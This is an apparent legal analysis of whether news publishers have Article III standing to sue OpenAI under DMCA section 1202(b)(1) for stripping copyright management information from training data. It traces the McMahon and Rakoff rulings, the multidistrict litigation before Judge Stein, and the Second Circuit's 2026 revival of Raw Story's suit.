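# Article III Standing for AI Training-Data Claims after Raw Story v. OpenAI and The Intercept v. OpenAI

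## The statute, the constitutional test and the two lawsuits

Companies train AI language models on very large collections of text, much of it copied from the web. Suppose a company saves a news article for training, and its software keeps the body of the story but drops the headline, the reporter's name and the copyright notice. If nobody outside the company ever sees that copy, has the company harmed the publisher?

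The answer matters in American law because a federal court may hear a claim only from someone with a real injury. Lawyers call this requirement Article III standing, after the article of the US Constitution that defines the power of the federal courts. In 2024 three news publishers raised the question in two New York lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. One judge dismissed the first suit for lack of standing, and another let the main claim in the second go forward. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court revived the dismissed suit, as Patton (2026) reported in *US Appeals Court Reopens News Outlets' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*.

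### Section 1202(b)(1)

The publishers sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 statute that adapted copyright law to digital media. Part of it protects copyright management information (CMI), which is information conveyed with a work that identifies it. The definition in the U.S. Code, *Title 17—Copyrights § 1202*, covers the title, the names of the author and the copyright owner, the copyright notice, the terms of use, and any numbers or links that lead to these. Most online news articles carry several of these details.

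Section 1202(b)(1) forbids intentionally removing or altering CMI, without authority from the owner or the law, while knowing or having reasonable grounds to know that doing so "will induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal an infringement". In *The Intercept Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2025) followed an earlier appeals decision in dividing this into four elements: the work carried CMI, the defendant removed or altered it, the defendant did so intentionally, and the defendant knew or had reasonable grounds to know that this would cause, aid or conceal copyright infringement.

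Two of the four elements concern the defendant's state of mind, so courts refer to a "double scienter" requirement (scienter means guilty knowledge). They usually cite *Mango v. BuzzFeed*, a 2020 decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York. But the wording they quote from *Mango* describes the companion provision, section 1202(b)(3), which forbids distributing works knowing that someone has removed their CMI. Both judges in the OpenAI cases applied the same double requirement to section 1202(b)(1).

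An accidental deletion does not meet the first state-of-mind requirement. The second is harder to define, and Rakoff explained it with two examples. A reader downloads an article and removes the CMI to make the page easier to read. A copywriting firm removes the CMI from other publications' articles and gives them to its clients as its own work. Both removed the CMI deliberately, but the firm's conduct is much more likely to lead to infringement, and the reader probably does not meet the knowledge requirement. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, had taken a similar approach in 2018 in *Stevens v. CoreLogic*. It required evidence from the plaintiff that infringement was likely, though not necessarily certain, to follow from the removal. The mere possibility of infringement that exists with any work was not enough.

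An ordinary infringement claim protects the owner's exclusive rights in the work, such as the right to copy it or to make new works from it. A company that copied an entire article with the byline and notices in place might well infringe copyright, but it would not have violated section 1202(b)(1). A plaintiff suing under section 1202(b)(1) does not have to show that an infringement has already taken place.

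The DMCA claim appeals to online publishers because section 1203, the statute's civil remedies provision, contains no registration condition. To sue for infringement, the owner of an American work must first register it with the Copyright Office, and late registration generally rules out statutory damages, which a plaintiff can take in place of proven losses. Registration is a heavy burden for a site that posts stories all day. Raw Story and AlterNet, the plaintiffs in the first suit, had published more than 400,000 articles and columns between them. Section 1203 allows "any person injured by a violation" to sue and sets statutory damages at $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation of section 1202.

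The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2025) allows larger awards per work for infringement, up to $150,000 if it is wilful, but counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. The DMCA figures are smaller, but they add up across thousands of short articles. The Intercept, the plaintiff in the second suit, found 6,484 addresses from its site in one OpenAI list. If a court counted one violation per address, which is only an assumption, the statutory range would be about $16 million to $162 million, without proof of lost revenue. A defendant who persuades the court that it had no reason to know of the violation can have the award reduced or cancelled.

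### Article III standing, from Spokeo to TransUnion

The Constitution determines whether Congress can make sums like these payable to a publisher with no other loss. Justice Brett Kavanaugh restated the general rule for the U.S. Supreme Court majority in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). A plaintiff must show an injury in fact that is concrete, particularized, and actual or imminent; that the defendant likely caused it; and that a court ruling would likely redress it. Kavanaugh also put the rule more bluntly, quoting an article by Antonin Scalia: "What's it to you?" The plaintiff bears the burden separately for each kind of relief, so a publisher might have standing to seek an order against future conduct but not damages for past conduct.

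The dispute in the OpenAI cases is over what counts as a "concrete" injury. Pollution of someone's land and money lost to fraud are clearly concrete injuries. The injury is harder to classify when a statute creates a right, sets damages for violating it, and lets people sue a company over a violation whose effects they may never have felt.

In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a breach of a statute was not enough by itself to give a plaintiff standing. Spokeo ran a website with searchable profiles of people, which employers and others consulted. *When Is a Person Harmed by a Privacy Violation?* (Solove, 2016) recounts that Thomas Robins sued because his profile contained inaccurate information. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires accuracy in such profiles and lets people sue over errors, but some errors, such as a wrong zip code, might break the rules and hurt nobody.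 The Court told lower courts to ask whether the alleged harm was closely related to one that American courts had traditionally accepted as grounds for a lawsuit, and to treat Congress's judgment as instructive. It then returned the case to the appeals court without deciding whether Robins had standing.

*TransUnion* showed how many claims that test could exclude. From 2002, TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, sold businesses an extra service that checked customers' names against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people as a "potential match". In February 2011, a salesman at a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell a car to one of them, Sergio Ramirez, because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife had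 to buy the car in her own name.

Ramirez sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, arguing that TransUnion had not used reasonable procedures to keep the files accurate. A jury awarded each member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. The appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million. Before the trial, the two sides had agreed that TransUnion sent the reports of only 1,853 class members to potential creditors during the seven months in question, a fact that later decided the case. The alerts for the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's own files.

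The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 could claim damages over the inaccurate files. Their injury resembled defamation, in which a damaging statement about a person is communicated to a third party. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was misleading but not strictly false, as defamation requires, but the majority answered that the old and new harms need not be exact duplicates. The 6,332 had no similar injury, because defamation has always required publication and the majority found no tradition of lawsuits over inaccurate information that merely sits in a file. They also argued that TransUnion might have sent their files out at any time. Kavanaugh wrote that a risk of future harm can support an injunction if it is imminent and substantial enough, but that the risk alone does not support a claim for damages unless it has caused some separate harm.

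Under the resulting test, a plaintiff with an intangible injury must identify a historical analogue, a harm long accepted as grounds for suit in American courts, and show that the new injury bears a close relationship to it. Congress may give legal force to harms that already exist, but it cannot create one by statute because, in Kavanaugh's words, "an injury in law is not an injury in fact." Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, would have let people sue whenever a company breached a duty it owed them individually. Under that rule, a publisher whose only complaint is a missing byline could have established standing much more easily.

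An article without its byline in a private training set closely resembles one of the 6,332 files. The publication requirement came from defamation, though, and a copyright owner may be able to compare its injury with another traditional harm that doesn't require publication. *No Concrete Harm, No Standing*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, quotes a statement that retaining information without disclosing it has traditionally given no ground for a lawsuit. But that statement is about information "lawfully obtained", and a publisher that never agreed to the copying would dispute that description of a training set.

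### The two complaints

The publishers filed both suits in federal court in Manhattan on 28 February 2024, under consecutive case numbers. Raw Story and AlterNet sued only OpenAI, under section 1202(b)(1), in what Raw Story later described to the court as a single-count complaint. They did not claim infringement, as the patent law blog Patently-O noted in *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024). The Intercept sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, and added a claim under section 1202(b)(3) that the two companies had distributed its articles without CMI.

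Neither plaintiff could inspect the training sets. OpenAI had disclosed some information about those used for its early models, but The Intercept complained that the company was "fully secret" about those used for GPT-4, the latest version when the suit began. Both plaintiffs therefore relied on the older disclosures and on public reconstructions, and their complaints named three collections. WebText and its successor, WebText2, consist of pages whose links on Reddit had received at least three "karma", a measure of users' approval. The third collection derives from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's copy of most of the internet.

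According to The Intercept, whose account Rakoff set out in detail, the CMI disappeared when OpenAI extracted clean text from web pages for training. OpenAI used two programs, Dragnet and Newspaper, to separate articles from the menus, advertisements, footers and links around them. Dragnet saves only the main text, so by The Intercept's account it drops the author, the title and the copyright notice. Newspaper can save the author and title if the user wants them, but it cannot save copyright notices. The Intercept alleged that OpenAI chose to leave the author and title out so that Newspaper's results would match Dragnet's.

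This last allegation matters for the element of intent. A company whose tool cannot save bylines can argue that it wanted only the text and lost the bylines as a side effect. That argument is harder to make if the tool offered an option to save them. The Intercept also alleged that OpenAI had used the same or similar methods for every version since GPT-2. It had no direct evidence for this and pleaded it "on information and belief", as American procedure permits when the other side holds the facts.

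The plaintiffs in the two cases differed most in how much they could show. Raw Story and AlterNet alleged that "thousands" of their articles had gone into the three collections without author, title or copyright information, and they relied on approximations of the sets to support this. They also argued that if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on articles with the CMI intact, it would have learned to include that information in its answers, which it generally did not do. They had little evidence about ChatGPT's outputs. They cited third-party statistics on how often an earlier version had produced plagiarized text, and argued that the current version would probably reproduce their own articles eventually. As Judge Colleen McMahon (2024) observed in *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.*, they did not allege that ChatGPT had given anyone a copy of their work without its CMI in response to any specific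 query. They asked for damages and an order requiring OpenAI to remove the stripped copies from its training sets.

After a hearing on 3 June 2024, Rakoff allowed The Intercept to amend its complaint because the first version seemed to lack specifics. The Intercept filed the new version on 21 June with the help of a data scientist. OpenAI had published a list of the 1,000 web domains that appeared most in WebText, and The Intercept cited the 6,484 distinct addresses from its site in that list. OpenWebText, a public recreation of WebText, contained 5,026. A recreation of C4, a Common Crawl set that Google had used and that The Intercept believed to be similar to OpenAI's, contained another 2,753. None of the articles in the C4 recreation had a copyright notice or terms of use, and the great majority lacked both author and title. The Intercept also ran Dragnet and Newspaper on three of its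 own pages and attached the results.

These numbers are good evidence that OpenAI collected The Intercept's pages. They are weaker evidence of what the stored copies looked like, since the C4 recreation follows Google's method and only the trial runs of the two programs bear directly on OpenAI's method. None of them shows that a stripped article reached anyone outside the company. To show that, The Intercept offered three instances of regurgitation, in which its data scientist had prompted ChatGPT to reproduce parts of its articles. OpenAI replied that the passages were trivial in length, that the prompts were highly contrived, and that The Intercept could not plausibly allege that any real user had typed anything similar.

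## How Judges McMahon and Rakoff reached opposite answers

On 7 November 2024, McMahon dismissed Raw Story and AlterNet's whole suit for lack of standing. On 21 November, Rakoff let The Intercept's section 1202(b)(1) claim against OpenAI go forward. He dismissed the section 1202(b)(3) claim against OpenAI and every claim against Microsoft with prejudice, so The Intercept could not bring them again. His short order gave only the results, and he published his reasons on 20 February 2025.

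Both judges were ruling on motions to dismiss, which test a complaint before the two sides exchange evidence, so they took the publishers' factual allegations as true and did not decide whether OpenAI had removed CMI from the articles. Both applied *TransUnion*, but they disagreed about what a publisher loses when its CMI is removed. Rao and Hopfinger (2025), two lawyers at Sterne Kessler, concluded in *Newsrooms vs. neural nets* that each court's description of the harm determined whether the DMCA claim survived.

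### Property as the analogue

Raw Story and AlterNet compared their injury to copyright infringement. They argued that section 1202(b)(1), like the exclusive rights to copy a work and to make derivative works such as translations, lets the owner decide how later versions may differ from the published one. The common law treats interference with property as an injury even if the owner loses nothing else, so on their argument, removing a byline was a sufficient injury.

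McMahon did not dispute the common law of property, but she denied that section 1202 protects property, since OpenAI could copy or adapt the articles without violating that section as long as it left the CMI in place. The owner's control over copies comes from other parts of the Copyright Act. *Beyond Infringement*, a Stanford Law Review note (Bersh 2026), makes the same distinction and adds the reverse case. A company that has a licence to copy a work, or that may be able to rely on fair use, the doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying, can still face a section 1202 claim if it removes the CMI. Either wrong can happen without the other, which is good evidence that section 1202 and the rules on copying protect different things.

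McMahon also considered why Congress passed the provision. A 1998 House report listed two aims, "preventing fraud and misinformation" in online commerce and meeting American obligations under two World Intellectual Property Organization treaties. Fraud and misinformation harm people when someone is misled, so on this reading a publisher has no injury to sue over until a stripped copy reaches a reader.

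The legislative history is less one-sided than that quotation suggests. In *Digital Millennium Copyright Act Claims in AI-Training Cases*, a client note from the law firm Skadden, Levi and Broitman point out that Congress also expected CMI to help owners track the use of their works and arrange licences. Licensing is one of the main ways owners earn money from copyright, so at least one of the statute's purposes is close to protecting property.

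Rakoff started from the history of copyright. Copyright claims are older than the Constitution, and Congress passed the first federal copyright statute in 1790. Congress has expanded owners' rights many times since, extending copyright to musical compositions in 1831 and giving authors the right to make derivative works in 1870. Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of sticks, each a separate right, and Rakoff wrote that the DMCA "adds another stick to the bundle".

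Rakoff accepted that a claim over CMI differs from a claim over copying, but he did not think the difference mattered. He relied on *Saba Capital v. Nuveen*, a 2023 Second Circuit decision about a fund whose shares did not all carry equal voting rights. The fund had asked whether the common law always let shareholders sue over unequal votes. The Second Circuit answered that a court should ask whether the injury has a close analogue, not whether the common law recognized the same legal right. Rakoff therefore did not need to find a historical lawsuit over missing CMI.

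Under *Saba*, a publisher doesn't need an exact precedent, but the court must still identify what the publisher lost in fact. The bundle-of-sticks argument has weaknesses here. If the CMI right counts as property because Congress placed it beside the other rights of copyright owners, Congress has come close to creating the injury by statute, which *TransUnion* forbids. The additions of 1831 and 1870 are also imperfect examples, since they gave owners control over uses of the work, while section 1202 protects information about the work. The copyright scholar William Patry wrote in *Article III Standing and DMCA Claims* (2025) that section 1202 rights are not copyright rights at all, even though they are in the same title of the U.S. Code. He nevertheless called McMahon's decision an outlier and Rakoff's the most thorough discussion so far.

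The statute's knowledge requirement gave Rakoff a better link between CMI and copyright. Because that requirement ties every violation to infringement, violations tend to make infringement more likely, and more infringement makes it less worthwhile for The Intercept "or some other publication" to produce new articles. Encouraging people to create is also copyright's traditional purpose. This partly answers McMahon's point about copying with the CMI intact, because it explains why Congress might protect a work by punishing the removal of its CMI.

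Rakoff acknowledged a gap in the argument, which is that the harm to incentives "is not always felt directly by The Intercept". A plaintiff needs an injury of its own, and under *TransUnion* a mere risk of future harm does not support damages. Rakoff used incentives to confirm that the two injuries were related, not as the injury itself, so the claim depends on the interference with property.

He also assumed that a plaintiff can sue for infringement without showing any further harm. Patry considers this easy because courts have heard such claims for so long. But two law professors, Sprigman and Van Houweling (2025), argued in a brief to the Ninth Circuit that after *TransUnion* even an infringement plaintiff must show a concrete injury. If they are right, a publisher cannot establish standing just by showing that its injury resembles infringement. Cotter (2023), in *Standing, Nominal Damages,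 and Nominal Damages "Workarounds" in Intellectual Property Law*, had already examined what *TransUnion* might mean for common monetary awards in intellectual property cases.

### Dissemination

OpenAI argued in both cases that no stripped article had been disseminated outside the company, except to The Intercept's own data scientist. McMahon was "not convinced" that removing identifying information without dissemination had any analogue in history or common law. The publishers alleged that OpenAI had trained on the stripped articles and still kept them, but they alleged no adverse effect. She thought their position amounted to Justice Thomas's dissent in *TransUnion*, under which the breach of a duty owed to a particular person is a sufficient injury.

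Dennis Crouch, the law professor who writes Patently-O, thought the ruling fit well with *TransUnion*'s treatment of credit files that never left the company. He also ranked CMI claims among the weakest copyright claims against AI developers.

Rakoff answered that the Supreme Court had required disclosure in *TransUnion* because it was comparing the injury to defamation, which requires disclosure, and that an injury to property does not require it. A landowner, for example, can sue a trespasser whom nobody else saw.

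This is a sound reading of *TransUnion*, but it helps a publisher only if the property comparison holds. The choice of analogue largely decided standing for both judges. McMahon could have accepted this reading and still dismissed the case, because she had already decided that section 1202 does not protect property. If Rakoff had chosen fraud and misinformation as his analogue, he would have had much more trouble rejecting the argument about dissemination.

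### Lost credit and unpaid use

Microsoft proposed a third comparison, to authors' moral rights (*droit moral*), and Rakoff considered it the defendants' strongest rebuttal. A publisher whose byline disappears seems to have lost credit for its work, an interest that some legal systems protect through moral rights. American law traditionally rejected these rights, so if lost credit is the real injury, its closest legal analogue is a claim that American courts would not hear.

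Rakoff replied that an injury can resemble more than one older harm. The Intercept's loss might somewhat resemble a loss of attribution, but The Intercept needed only one close analogue, and he found it in property. His reply states the test fairly but doesn't explain why property describes the loss better than attribution does.

American law protects credit in some situations. In the Raw Story case, OpenAI conceded that if ChatGPT gave users the publishers' work without its CMI, the injury would have clear historical analogues, including defamation, unfair competition and "reverse passing off" (presenting another person's work as one's own). A 2021 post on the technology policy blog Project DISCO similarly predicted that courts would find concrete harm when someone embeds another person's work on a web page without credit and passes it off as their own. These wrongs generally involve an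 audience. The comparison with attribution therefore depends on dissemination and gives little help to a publisher whose stripped article stays in a private file.

McMahon suspected that the publishers cared little about credit. Near the end of her order, she wrote that their true grievance was OpenAI's use of their articles to develop ChatGPT without paying them. She cited their allegation that OpenAI had signed licences with large copyright owners but offered Raw Story and AlterNet nothing. She did not decide whether unpaid use is a concrete injury, but held that it was not the type of harm Congress had addressed in section 1202(b)(1).

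The lawyer Barry Sookman read the complaint similarly. He thought the publishers had left out infringement claims to avoid a fight over fair use, and he described the ruling as the first to dismiss a CMI claim for lack of standing.

A plaintiff's motive does not decide whether it has been injured, so McMahon's remark could not have settled the case by itself. The remark does point to a causation problem, though. A lost licence fee is a monetary loss, the most familiar kind of concrete harm. But if OpenAI had kept every byline and copyright notice, it could still have paid nothing, and the publishers would have lost the same fee. That makes it hard to blame the loss on the missing CMI.

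### Future harm

The publishers also wanted an injunction requiring OpenAI to delete the copies stripped of CMI. This required a separate analysis because a substantial risk of future harm can be enough for standing to seek an injunction. OpenAI had conceded that distributing the articles without CMI would be the kind of injury that standing requires, so McMahon had to decide only how likely such distribution was.

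Judge McMahon wrote that, given the quantity of material involved, the chance of ChatGPT producing plagiarized content from one of the publishers' articles "seems remote". ChatGPT had trained on most of the internet and combined relevant information from many sources into each answer. The publishers' statistics about plagiarism by an earlier version did not show a substantial risk from the current one. She added that the publishers had not alleged, and could not allege, that the information in their articles was copyrighted. Copyright protects the wording of a news story but not the facts in it.

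That last point covers answers that restate the news in new words, but not regurgitation, which the publishers had also alleged. The inference from the size of the training set is also open to question. Any one answer may be very unlikely to copy a given article, but the publishers had thousands of articles in the sets and ChatGPT has many users. Still, the publishers had the burden and had not offered a single example of such copying. McMahon was sceptical that they could do better, but she was willing to consider a new complaint, at least for the injunction.

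OpenAI made a similar argument before Rakoff, based on the contrived prompts that had produced The Intercept's three regurgitations. He refused to consider it when deciding standing. He cited *City of Waukesha v. EPA*, a 2003 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., under which judges must assume at that stage that the plaintiff will win on the merits. Otherwise a judge might mistake a weak claim for a lack of injury and dismiss it. Rakoff therefore assumed that the missing CMI had concealed OpenAI's own infringement and helped ChatGPT's users infringe.

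The warning makes sense for elements of the claim, such as what OpenAI had reason to know. It has less force against McMahon's ruling on the injunction because, under *TransUnion*, standing to seek an injunction depends on the likelihood of future harm. Rakoff's opinion does not discuss injunctive relief separately.

### The private database on the merits

After finding standing, Rakoff tested the two theories he had just assumed to be true. He wrote that it was "difficult to understand" how, under the first theory, removing CMI from articles in a non-public database could conceal infringement. If The Intercept meant that the removal hid the infringement from ChatGPT's users, the first theory mostly repeated the second.

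The second theory persuaded Rakoff. The Intercept alleged that ChatGPT still sometimes reproduced its journalism without CMI, and it had the three examples to support this. It also alleged that OpenAI had promoted ChatGPT as a tool for producing content to share with others, and had promised to pay the costs of commercial users sued for infringement. Rakoff found these allegations sufficient, at that early stage, to suggest that OpenAI knew removing CMI could help users infringe.

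A judge can assume a theory for standing and doubt it on the merits without formal contradiction. But doing so weakens the practical effect of Rakoff's ruling that an injury to property needs no publication. A publisher with no evidence about ChatGPT's outputs would have standing before him. It would then have to show that OpenAI had reason to expect infringement, and if concealment in a private database does not count, it would probably need to show that stripped text was likely to reach users. Rao and Hopfinger see a second split between the judges over the relevance of outputs. The split is partly about when outputs matter, since McMahon required them to hear the claim and Rakoff relied on them to let it continue.

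Other judges may be more receptive to the concealment theory. The Second Circuit held in *Mango* that the concealed infringement can be the defendant's own. As Bersh notes, Judge Sidney Stein, also in Manhattan, ruled in 2025 that other publishers had plausibly alleged that OpenAI's removal of CMI concealed its own infringement.

### Whether the complaints explain the difference

Before Rakoff published his reasons, Levi and Broitman suggested that the results differed because The Intercept had examples of ChatGPT reproducing text from its articles and Raw Story did not. The examples they described were slight. For each one, The Intercept gave ChatGPT four paragraphs of an article and the first sentence of the fifth, and told it to supply only the continuation. ChatGPT completed the next 20 or so words.

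Rakoff's opinion does not support that explanation. He used the three examples on the merits, and his reasoning on standing did not depend on them. Under that reasoning, Raw Story and AlterNet would have had standing without any regurgitation, although they might well have lost on the knowledge requirement. The examples probably would not have saved The Intercept's damages claim before McMahon either, because the only known recipient of the text was The Intercept's own expert, who already had the article. They might have helped it seek an injunction, since they at least showed that ChatGPT could still reproduce some of its text. But the difference in pleadings does not explain why the judges ruled differently on damages.

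McMahon accepted, for the purposes of the motion, the allegation that OpenAI trained on the articles, but held that it did not amount to an injury. IP & Media Law Updates, a blog from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, called the two sets of claims "nearly identical" and incorrectly reported that she had found too little support for the allegation.

According to the same blog, the most notable thing about Rakoff's opinion was that it never mentioned McMahon's. The litigation tracker Chat GPT Is Eating the World made the same criticism in *Judge Rakoff's long-awaited decision allowing DMCA 1202(b)(1) claim to proceed*, as did the Mass Law Blog. Rakoff had no duty to follow a colleague on the same court, but he had reason to know about her ruling because OpenAI had filed a supplemental brief about it before his November order.

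Rakoff answered the defendants on dissemination and attribution, but he did not address McMahon's example of copying with the CMI intact or the House report on fraud and misinformation. That left lawyers with two conflicting decisions from the same courthouse and no explanation of where he thought McMahon went wrong. In *Section 1202(b) and AI*, a student note in the Journal of the Copyright Society, Crusey (2025) took the conflict as a sign that even the threshold for bringing these claims was uncertain. She expected standing to matter most in suits like Raw Story's, which allege the removal of CMI but not infringement.

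## The appeal and the Second Circuit's narrower ground

McMahon had let Raw Story and AlterNet propose a better complaint. They did so on 21 November 2024, the same day Rakoff let The Intercept's claim go forward. Loevy & Loevy, the law firm representing all three publishers, modelled the new complaint on one it had written for the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom also suing OpenAI.

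The new complaint gave exact counts instead of alleging "thousands" of articles. The publishers found 33,598 addresses from Raw Story's site and 23,183 from AlterNet's in OpenAI's list of the domains in WebText. If a court counted one violation per address, the minimum statutory award would be about $142 million. A data scientist also ran Dragnet on pages from both sites. Every copy the publishers examined lacked the copyright notice, and most lacked the author and title.

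McMahon had objected that a stripped article in a private file injures nobody. The publishers could not meet that objection with better numbers, so they offered two other accounts of the injury.

### Copying and unjust enrichment

One account started from how text extraction works. The proposed complaint later attached to Raw Story Media and AlterNet Media's *Notice of Motion* (2025) alleged that OpenAI first downloaded and saved each web page, since keeping a copy is cheaper than collecting the page again if a dataset becomes corrupted. Dragnet or Newspaper then extracted the body of the article and made a further copy of that text alone. The byline remained on the publisher's site and was missing only from the new copy. On this account, OpenAI removed the CMI by copying the articles without permission, which is the basic wrong in copyright law.

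Raw Story Media and AlterNet Media's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Their Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2025) explains how this argument differed from the one McMahon had rejected. The publishers had originally claimed that removing CMI always interferes with property, which would give standing to everyone with a valid section 1202(b)(1) claim. Now they claimed standing only for owners whose CMI was removed through prima facie infringement, meaning copying that infringes unless the defendant establishes a defence such as fair use. This theory probably would not support a claim against a licensed distributor that deleted a byline from a file it already held, without making another copy.

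OpenAI objected that the publishers had not brought an infringement claim or alleged that they had registered their copyrights. The publishers correctly replied that registration is a condition of suing for infringement, not of owning a copyright. This explains much of the theory's appeal to online publishers, who could use an infringement they cannot sue over to establish standing for a DMCA claim. OpenAI also argued that the allegations about copying described its own conduct, not any harm to the publishers. The publishers answered that infringement has always counted as a harm in itself.

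They also compared the injury to unjust enrichment, a ground for making someone give up gains that rightly belong to another. OpenAI had profited from the stripped articles, they argued, and the law has long allowed such claims even when the plaintiff lost no money. They relied on *Packer v. Raging Capital Management*, where the Second Circuit in 2024 allowed a claim to a large investor's short-term trading profits without proof of a separate economic loss.

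If standing did require dissemination, the publishers wanted discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, into whether ChatGPT had given their articles to users. OpenAI pointed out that other plaintiffs had found examples without discovery. But those plaintiffs had written the prompts themselves, and Raw Story and AlterNet wanted to know what ordinary users had received. They had no examples of their own, which they blamed on recent changes to ChatGPT.

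On 3 April 2025, McMahon refused to allow the new complaint. She held again that removing CMI is not a concrete injury without dissemination and that copyright infringement is not a close analogue. On unjust enrichment, she wrote that the publishers had not explained how the money "would have found its way to or from Plaintiffs' pockets". She did not discuss *Packer*, where the Second Circuit had found standing based on the defendant's gain alone, so her unjust enrichment ruling was the least secure part of the order.

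### The transfer to Judge Stein

Later the same day, a panel of federal judges combined the copyright suits against OpenAI into one multidistrict litigation (MDL), in which a single judge handles everything before trial, and assigned it to Judge Stein. OpenAI had requested the MDL in December 2024, citing the conflict between McMahon's and Rakoff's decisions as a reason. The publishers opposed the request, arguing that the decisions might not actually conflict because The Intercept's complaint contained more facts. After Rakoff published his reasons, the publishers accepted that the two decisions could not be reconciled.

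On 4 April, one day after McMahon's refusal, Stein ruled on standing in the suits by The New York Times, the Daily News and the Center for Investigative Reporting. He followed Rakoff, holding that removing CMI injures the owner's property right in the work and that standing does not require dissemination. He still dismissed the Times's section 1202(b)(1) claim against OpenAI on grounds other than standing, but allowed the newspaper to amend it. In December 2025 he ruled on a suit by the digital publisher Ziff Davis. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* describes that decision as confirming that a claim over the intentional removal of CMI can survive a motion to dismiss.

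Raw Story and AlterNet were now the only plaintiffs in the MDL to have lost a CMI claim against OpenAI for lack of standing. On 18 April 2025 they asked Stein to reconsider McMahon's orders. They argued that OpenAI had obtained the MDL to avoid inconsistent rulings and should not benefit from one. They cited a 2013 decision in which the Second Circuit reopened claims over the September 11 attacks because similar plaintiffs had received different treatment. They also argued that McMahon had never entered a formal final judgment. If so, Stein would have had more freedom to change her orders.

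On 18 June, Stein refused to reopen the dismissal, even though it conflicted with his own view of standing. According to *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, he held that an inconsistency between rulings in an MDL was not the "extraordinary circumstance" needed to reopen a final order. His decision was about the finality of orders and gave McMahon's reasoning no new support.

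### The hearing

The publishers appealed in July 2025. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation (Raw Story Media)* lists two questions for the Second Circuit: whether the publishers had alleged a harm closely related to a historical injury and, if not, whether they were entitled to discovery about dissemination.

Judges Richard Wesley, Dennis Jacobs and Eunice Lee heard the case on 18 March 2026. In *2nd Circuit Hears Media Companies' Attempt To Revive AI Copyright Suit*, the legal news service Mealey's (2026) described the issue as whether downloading content and removing its CMI was enough for an injury or whether the law required something more. This description combined downloading and removal, as the publishers' new theory did.

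Keller (2026), in *2nd Circ. Judge Unimpressed By OpenAI's IP Suit Stance*, reported that one judge was surprised when OpenAI's lawyer, Luke McCloud, could not explain whether its system duplicated the articles while allegedly removing CMI. The answer was central to the new theory, and only OpenAI could give it from direct knowledge. *OpenAI faces skeptical Second Circuit panel in Raw Story Media appeal* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg Law report that Wesley and Jacobs both asked McCloud highly sceptical questions, though Jacobs's eventual vote did not reflect that scepticism.

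### The majority's ruling

On 4 December 2026 the court ruled for the publishers by two votes to one, with Wesley writing for the majority. *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Wesley found the publishers had plausibly alleged that OpenAI's process for removing CMI itself involved making unauthorized copies of their articles. This allegation was enough for standing. The majority left the question of whether removing CMI is an injury on its own "for another day".

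With the copying theory, the majority did not have to look for an older wrong that resembles a missing byline. Infringement claims have a long history and do not require anyone outside the defendant company to see the copy. The majority could therefore find an injury without deciding whether ChatGPT had ever shown a stripped article to a user. The fallback request for discovery also no longer mattered for standing.

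The court vacated the judgment and returned the case "with directions to grant leave to amend the complaint", as quoted in Raw Story's own report of the decision (2026). This remedy suits the majority's reasoning, because the publishers developed the copying theory only after McMahon dismissed their original complaint.

Patton described the suit as one accusing OpenAI of copyright infringement, but the publishers' legal claim is that OpenAI removed CMI in violation of section 1202(b)(1). They allege infringing copying to show their injury and OpenAI's knowledge.

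### Jacobs's dissent

Jacobs objected that the publishers would have suffered the same alleged harm whether or not the CMI had stayed attached to their articles. If OpenAI had used an extraction program that kept every title, byline and copyright notice, it would still have copied the same articles, and the publishers would have had the same grievance about copying. But they would have had no claim under section 1202(b)(1), because OpenAI would have removed no CMI.

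Copying can injure a publisher, but on this objection the violation did not cause the injury. Article III requires a link between the harm and the conduct the plaintiff is suing over. Without that requirement, a publisher with a real grievance about copying could use it to sue over any technical breach that happened at the same time.

*TransUnion* had such a link because complying with the statute would have prevented the harm. If the company had used reasonable procedures to check its files, as the statute required, creditors would have received the 1,853 reports without the false alerts. OpenAI, however, could have complied fully with section 1202(b)(1) and still copied every article. The dissent thus strengthens McMahon's point about copying with the CMI intact.

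The majority answers that, on the publishers' account, OpenAI removed the bylines by making new copies of the articles without them, not by copying the articles and then deleting the bylines in a separate step. The same act therefore produced both the alleged violation and the alleged injury. A defender of this reasoning can say that a court should look at what OpenAI did, not at a lawful method it might have used instead. Much then depends on whether the court treats the claim as being about the extraction of the publishers' text, which caused the copying, or only about the omission of their CMI, which did not.

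The new complaint's allegations partly support each side. OpenAI allegedly saved the whole page before extracting the text, so the extraction produced an additional copy. If OpenAI had trained directly on the saved pages, it might have made one fewer copy. But extraction also removed menus and advertisements, which OpenAI would probably have wanted to do anyway. The publishers themselves alleged that Newspaper could have kept the author and title. Using that option would have produced just as many copies.

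Jacobs seems to have the better argument if the test is strictly whether compliance would have prevented the harm. But the majority's position is easier to defend at this early stage, because judges must accept plausible allegations and OpenAI's lawyer could not describe the process.

Standing based on copying may also be less secure later in the case. Plaintiffs must support their standing with evidence as a suit progresses, and under the Copyright Act fair use is not infringement. If a court decided that OpenAI's copying for training was fair use, OpenAI could argue that the publishers had lost the injury the majority relied on. The publishers would then need another injury, and the court might have to decide whether removal alone is enough. The theory that revived the suit could therefore require the publishers to litigate fair use, which Sookman thought they had tried to avoid.

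### What remains of the district judges' reasoning

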